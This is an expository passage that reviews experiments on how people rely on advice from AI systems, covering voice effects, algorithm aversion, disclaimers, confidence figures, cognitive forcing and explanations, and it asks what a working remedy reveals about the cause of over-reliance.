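Social influence is harder to find when the adviser is software, but it may not disappear completely. In *Trust Me on This One* (Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers, 2021), 163 people took an online general knowledge quiz with a virtual assistant. They answered each question, received a comment from the assistant, and could then change their answer. About a third read the comments as text, another third heard them in a synthetic voice, and the rest heard recordings of an actor.

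The assistant was a script that never confirmed anyone's first answer. Many of its comments were true but misleading. When people had to say how many rings are on the Olympic flag, which has five, it said that the rings represent the continents and that there are seven continents. When they had to say which planet is third from the sun, it just said that it thought their answer was incorrect, even if they had chosen Earth.

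| How the comments came | People | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 55 | 19% |
| Synthetic voice | 54 | 23% |
| Human voice | 54 | 30% |

Only the difference between text and the human voice was statistically significant. The synthetic voice fell in between, and the study was too small to show whether it differed from either.

People received almost the same information in every group, so something about the voice made them change more answers. They may have found a voice awkward to ignore, which would be a weaker form of the social pressure that a person in the room exerts. They may also have thought that a system with a natural voice was more advanced and therefore knew more. Schreuter and colleagues favour credibility as the main reason people followed the assistant at all, since few people want a computer's approval, but they did not ask people how competent they found it.

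Two other results fit that view. People who said they knew something about AI changed their answers less often, presumably because they expected less of it. A questionnaire about how readily people give in to others in everyday life did not predict how often they changed their answers. It should have if they were giving in to the assistant in the same way.

There are also more mundane explanations. The recordings played automatically, whereas people could skip the text. The actor sometimes added an "oh" or an "uhm", which may have sounded like genuine doubt about the answer. And because every participant received comments, the experiment can't show how many answers people would have changed just from seeing the question again.

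Pressure can also come from the people around an AI system. They may want a user to follow its advice, as the weld inspector's manager did, or they may think less of her for following it, as Almog's workers feared. A user who responds to such pressure might behave the same way with a printed checklist.

### People or machines as advisers

Before chatbots, much of the research on advice from software asked whether people prefer it to advice from other people. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became less willing to rely on a statistical model after seeing it make some forecasting errors, even when it had done better than the human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion". In 2019 Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called "algorithm appreciation".

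The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and Logg's had not. People may start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it quickly once they see an error. Neither finding shows that people generally overestimate algorithms, since an algorithm's advice may deserve more weight than a person's.

To test whether people prefer one kind of adviser for its own sake, researchers have to hold accuracy constant. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*. Their 60 participants each played an assistant physician choosing between two diagnoses. In each of 52 cases, participants saw one symptom and the opinions of one to three other clinicians, some human and some AI. The researchers told participants that every symptom and every clinician pointed to the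 right disease 66.7% of the time, and that each clinician had independent information.

With those figures, each piece of evidence should double the odds of the disease it points to. The researchers estimated how far each kind of evidence actually moved people's stated confidence. They expressed this as a weight, where 1 means exactly as far as the evidence justifies. (This differs from the weight on advice used for numerical estimates, which runs from 0 to 1.)

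| Evidence | Weight | Accuracy that would justify this weight |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own symptom | 1.41 | 73% |
| A human clinician | 1.00 | 67% |
| An AI clinician | 0.87 | 65% |

People gave the AI clinicians significantly less weight than the human ones, but the difference was small. They treated an AI that was right 67% of the time as if it were right 65% of the time. Their larger error was giving too much weight to the symptom they had seen for themselves. These results don't suggest that people overestimate AI advice when they know how accurate it is.

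Zhong and colleagues call the extra weight on human advice "normative influence". They use the term for any additional weight given to one of two equally accurate sources, which is broader than Deutsch and Gerard's idea of meeting other people's expectations. The human clinicians were fictional and could not approve or disapprove, and participants earned a little more for right answers and accurate confidence ratings. It seems at least as likely that some people did not quite believe the AI clinicians were as accurate as the human ones, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

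In a second study, 50 people saw similar cases, with a bar chart showing the clinicians' accuracy, which varied from case to case. Three AI clinicians disagreed with one human, or three humans with one AI. The preference for humans disappeared. People gave both kinds of clinician a weight of 0.30, treating one who was right 70% of the time as if they were right only about 56% of the time. They followed the majority in 75% of cases when it was the more accurate side and in just under a third when it was the less accurate side, whether the majority was human or AI.

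The researchers suggest that visible accuracy figures draw attention away from who is giving the advice. That is plausible, but participants may also have found the task too complicated. They chose the more likely diagnosis 68% of the time both when the evidence made it 56% likely and when the evidence made it 99% likely. People who respond so little to the evidence may not show a small preference for human advisers even if they have one.

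Zhong and colleagues suggest that people in the first study may also have given AI advice less weight because they thought of several AI clinicians as a single adviser. This would have been a mistake in the experiment, because participants were told that each AI clinician had independent information. It would be a sensible assumption about chatbots that run on the same language model, as it was about robots that run the same software.

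## Reducing over-reliance according to its cause

Over-reliance on AI advice can have several causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Researchers have tested many remedies, usually without first finding out why their participants over-relied.

### Less reliance or better judgement

A remedy can reduce over-reliance just by making people follow less advice, both good and bad. The person in the earlier example would get 70 of 100 questions right alone and 85 by always following an AI system. Suppose a warning makes her reject a fifth of the AI's answers that differ from hers, regardless of whether they are right. She keeps 2.1 right answers that she would have given up, but she misses 5.1 corrections, so her score falls to 82. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as both using advice when it helps and ignoring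 it when it doesn't.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an online experiment in which dermatologists who trusted an AI system more made better use of its correct advice but were worse at rejecting its wrong advice. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that lowering trust across the board would reduce errors from following wrong advice and increase errors from ignoring correct advice.

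In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both kinds of error. They had 400 people answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, then read advice from GPT-4o and answer again. Some people saw the advice with a general disclaimer ("Remember to verify this information..."), some saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and some saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

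| Form of the advice | Adopted good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and the implied answer made people reject significantly more bad advice. They may also have made people adopt good advice less often, but those decreases were not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between adopting good and bad advice (p = 0.04). But Bo and colleagues tested that ratio 12 times across two tasks, so one significant result could be due to chance.

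In the second task, people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, and the disclaimer made them move less towards the advice in general. The share who fully adopted bad advice fell from 32% to 21%. The share who fully adopted good advice fell from 47% to 39%, but this drop was not significant. Highlighting significantly reduced full adoption of good advice, to 30%.

These drawbacks would be greater with a chatbot that is usually right. On the logic questions, good and bad advice were equally common. If the advice were right in 90 of every 100 disagreements and people reacted to the highlighting in the same way, they would adopt about 13 fewer right answers and about two fewer wrong ones.

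### Correcting people's opinion of the AI

Accuracy figures affect how much people rely on an AI system. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI system performed equally well throughout, but people followed it more when the researchers stated a high accuracy rate and less when they stated a low one. This supports the view that people's beliefs about a system's accuracy are one cause of reliance. However, users can't tell from an overall figure which answers are wrong, and too many figures may confuse them, as may have happened in the second study by Zhong and colleagues.

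A confidence figure for each answer should do better, because it gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others. Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested this by having 94 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI system's confidence figures matched its accuracy. It was right on 6 of the 10 cases where its confidence averaged 60%, and on 9 of the 10 where it averaged 90%. People who saw these figures over-relied less but under-relied more, and they were no more accurate than people who saw only the predictions. They seem to have taken the figures partly as a reason to doubt the system in general. Expressing uncertainty in words can have a similar effect. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a language model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person.

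Practice with feedback can raise or lower people's opinion of an AI system. In another face-matching study that Kokje and colleagues describe, people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Those who repeatedly saw the AI system give correct advice came to rely on it more. This should happen if people are learning how good the system is, so feedback reduces over-reliance only when the system is worse than they had thought.

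Visible errors are more useful when they help people spot a particular wrong answer. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people followed fewer wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. People don't get this warning when a wrong answer has a consistent explanation.

### Correcting people's opinion of themselves

In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, people were 0.49 percentage points more likely to change their decision after AI advice for each point lower their confidence was on a 100-point scale. Telling people how accurate their own decisions are might therefore reduce over-reliance among those who underrate themselves and under-reliance among those who overrate themselves.

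Ma and colleagues tried to correct both mistakes. In their third study, 57 people first made practice predictions about incomes. After each prediction, they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, with a summary at the end. They and 60 people without this training then made predictions with the AI system, which was right 75% of the time. The training brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy and significantly reduced under-reliance, but not over-reliance.

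Even the reduction in under-reliance may not have come from better use of advice. Ma and colleagues counted people as under-relying whenever they ended up wrong although the AI was right. Someone who gets better at judging incomes will do this less often, even if she treats advice as before. Before seeing any advice, the trained group got 78% right, more than the untrained group. In cases where a person's first answer conflicted with the AI's, the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

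Training made people more likely to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This reduced errors when the AI's confidence matched its correctness and increased them when it didn't. People who have learned when to doubt themselves can still be misled by an AI that is confident and wrong.

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, people judged which of two texts a human had written. Feedback barely changed their average confidence (4.2 out of 7 with feedback, 4.3 without). But people without feedback were right less than half the time when they were most certain, while those with feedback were much more accurate when they felt certain. They had learned when to trust themselves, which users need to know when an AI disagrees with them. The experiment involved no AI advice, though, so it can only suggest that such training would reduce over-reliance.

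### Relieving pressure

There is less evidence for remedies against pressure, and most of it comes from experiments on other topics. Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed much less after writing down their own answers, but the pressure on them came from other people. The case for letting people disagree with an AI system in private is inferred from such experiments and from the choice model. Privacy could also increase reliance among people like Almog's workers, who followed the AI less when an evaluator could see them switching.

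An adviser could also invite people to disagree. The robot in Holbrook's drone experiment came close to this by stressing that the decisions were the participant's, but every participant heard this reminder, so it is unclear whether it helped. An adviser could go further and argue against its own recommendation. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a language model did this when a user's trust was high, and gave reasons for its recommendation when trust was low. Over-reliance among high-trust users was 42%, compared with 56% without the adjustment, and under-reliance among low-trust users was 44%, compared with 65%. These figures are rough because each condition had only 30 people. The counterarguments also gave people information, so they may have worked by changing people's beliefs rather than by making disagreement less awkward.

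Making a system less human-like should help if people defer to it out of politeness. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which more human-like language increased reliance, and people in Schreuter's quiz changed more answers for a human voice than for text. Wang and colleagues tested this with two versions of their healthcare robot video. In one, the robot greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, expressed empathy and gestured, and in the other it did none of these. Among people who chose one of the two times, 62 of 84 followed the sociable robot and 51 of 82 followed the plain one. The difference is in the expected direction but not significant, and the participants had little reason to be polite because they were only imagining themselves as the user.

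### Getting people to think first

If people follow a chatbot because they don't bother to check its answers, the natural remedy is to make them think before they see an answer, or to make checking more worthwhile, as Shaw and Nave did with rewards and feedback.

Interventions that make people think first are called cognitive forcing functions, and researchers borrowed them from fields such as medicine and aviation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested them with AI advice, using data from 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

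When the AI was wrong, people who had to take one of these extra steps chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion at once. The extra steps also raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. People without any AI were correct 49% of the time on the same questions, so the extra steps recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

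Over all the questions, however, forcing made almost no difference (57% right compared with 56%). Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation suggests they found the right ingredient on about 67% of those questions instead of 72%. Forcing also mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

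Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, had more success with the bat-and-ball puzzle and the Monty Hall probability puzzle. People who could try a puzzle before consulting ChatGPT got 67% right, compared with 49% for people who had ChatGPT from the start and 33% for people without it. But ChatGPT's answers were always right, so we can't tell from this experiment whether thinking first protects people from wrong ones. Those who tried first also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions as those who had it from the start (1.33 each instead of 0.63), so thinking first apparently made them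 use the AI more. They also had two attempts at each puzzle, and no group had two attempts without ChatGPT, so the extra attempt may explain some of their advantage.

Kokje and colleagues tested having people answer before seeing the verdict of an AI system that made mistakes. The 86 participants judged pairs of faces, and the system was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one condition, its verdict appeared beside the faces. In another, participants answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's breakdown of participants' decisions.

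| Pairs judged correctly | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any advice | 89% | 74% | 88% |
| Advice shown with the faces | 94% | 72% | 92% |
| Answer first, advice only on disagreement | 96% | 62% | 93% |

Kokje and colleagues report that over-reliance fell from 2.1% to 0.9% of all decisions when people answered first. But they count only wrong advice that people saw, which leaves out the pairs that a person had misjudged in the same way as the AI, where no warning appeared. With those included, people were wrong on 38% of the pairs that the AI got wrong when they answered first, compared with 28% when they saw the advice from the start.

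The remedy looks even worse when error rates are compared with those of people's first answers. Before seeing any advice, people misjudged 26% of these pairs. Wrong advice shown beside the faces raised that by about 3 percentage points, while wrong advice that contradicted an answer they had already given raised it by 12. People may have taken the contradiction as a correction, although the researchers had told them that it did not necessarily mean they were wrong. Because the AI was usually right when it contradicted people, overall accuracy was still slightly higher when they answered first, but the difference was not significant.

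In another of their experiments, 80 people could choose whether to see the advice. They asked for it on 27% of the pairs, and seem to have done so mostly when they were unsure. They then tended to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was no better than when the advice always appeared.

### Why explanations have mixed results

An explanation could help people judge an answer, but it may also just make the answer more convincing. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources worked better because they reduced reliance on wrong answers and still increased reliance on right ones, though less than explanations did.

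Effort may explain part of this difference. According to *AI Watchdog*, a set of five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, a marked route through a maze is quick to check because a person can see whether it crosses a wall. Checking an argument about a law-school question may take as long as answering the question.

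Showing only part of a solution makes people do some of the work, but it isn't clearly better than showing all of it. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which partial solutions led people to follow fewer wrong answers than no explanation did, but complete solutions worked better still. Bo's implied answers in the jar task also left people to do the last calculation themselves. The share who moved towards good advice at all fell from 91% to 67%, perhaps because some people decided the calculation wasn't worth doing.

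Adding written analysis does not necessarily help either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, with recommendations from an AI model. Some also received analysis written by a language model, either all at once or piece by piece. Neither version significantly changed their accuracy or their reliance on the recommendations.

### What a successful remedy reveals about the cause

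A remedy can reduce over-reliance without removing its cause. So people didn't necessarily over-rely from laziness just because making them think first helped, or overrate the AI just because a warning helped. For example, someone who greatly overrates a chatbot will catch its mistake if a reward persuades her to work out the answer herself, and she may go on overrating it afterwards.

Answering first is especially hard to interpret because it changes several things at once. The person puts in more effort and has her own answer to compare with the advice. She may also want to be consistent with what she has already said. If someone else has seen her answer, she may be embarrassed to change it, and that embarrassment could outweigh any pressure to agree with the AI.

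Researchers could separate these effects by comparing four groups. The first would see the advice immediately. Before seeing it, the second would study the question for a fixed time without answering, the third would write down a private answer, and the fourth would announce an answer. If studying the question helped as much as answering it, the likely reason would be effort. If only announcing an answer helped, the likely reason would be public commitment. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, waiting 30 seconds worked about as well as answering first, which favours effort, but with roughly 45 people per design, the researchers could easily have missed a difference. People's reported trust in the AI fell slightly, from 3.91 to 3.72 out of 5, and the drop was not statistically significant, so a lower opinion of the AI probably doesn't explain much of the improvement.

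Bo and colleagues also had participants in all four conditions answer first. Their results therefore show what a disclaimer adds for people who have already thought about the question, and it might do more or less for people who haven't. It is also unclear how the disclaimer worked. People who saw it did not rate the advice as significantly less accurate, and they spent about as long on it as people who saw plain advice. They may have read "remember to verify" as a hint about what the researchers wanted (a demand effect). Bo and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have guessed the study was about reliance and become more cautious.

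A remedy can fail even when it targets a real cause, because it may not change that cause enough. Ma's training improved the overall match between people's confidence and their accuracy, but it did not significantly reduce the share of answers on which they were underconfident. This result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that self-doubt causes over-reliance.

A better test would measure the causes before trying the remedies. Researchers could ask people to estimate the AI's accuracy and their own, then randomly assign them to see the AI's accuracy record, their own record or neither. If mistaken beliefs cause over-reliance, each record should help mainly the people whose mistake it corrects. If both records helped everyone equally, people might be treating any accuracy figure as a reminder to be careful.
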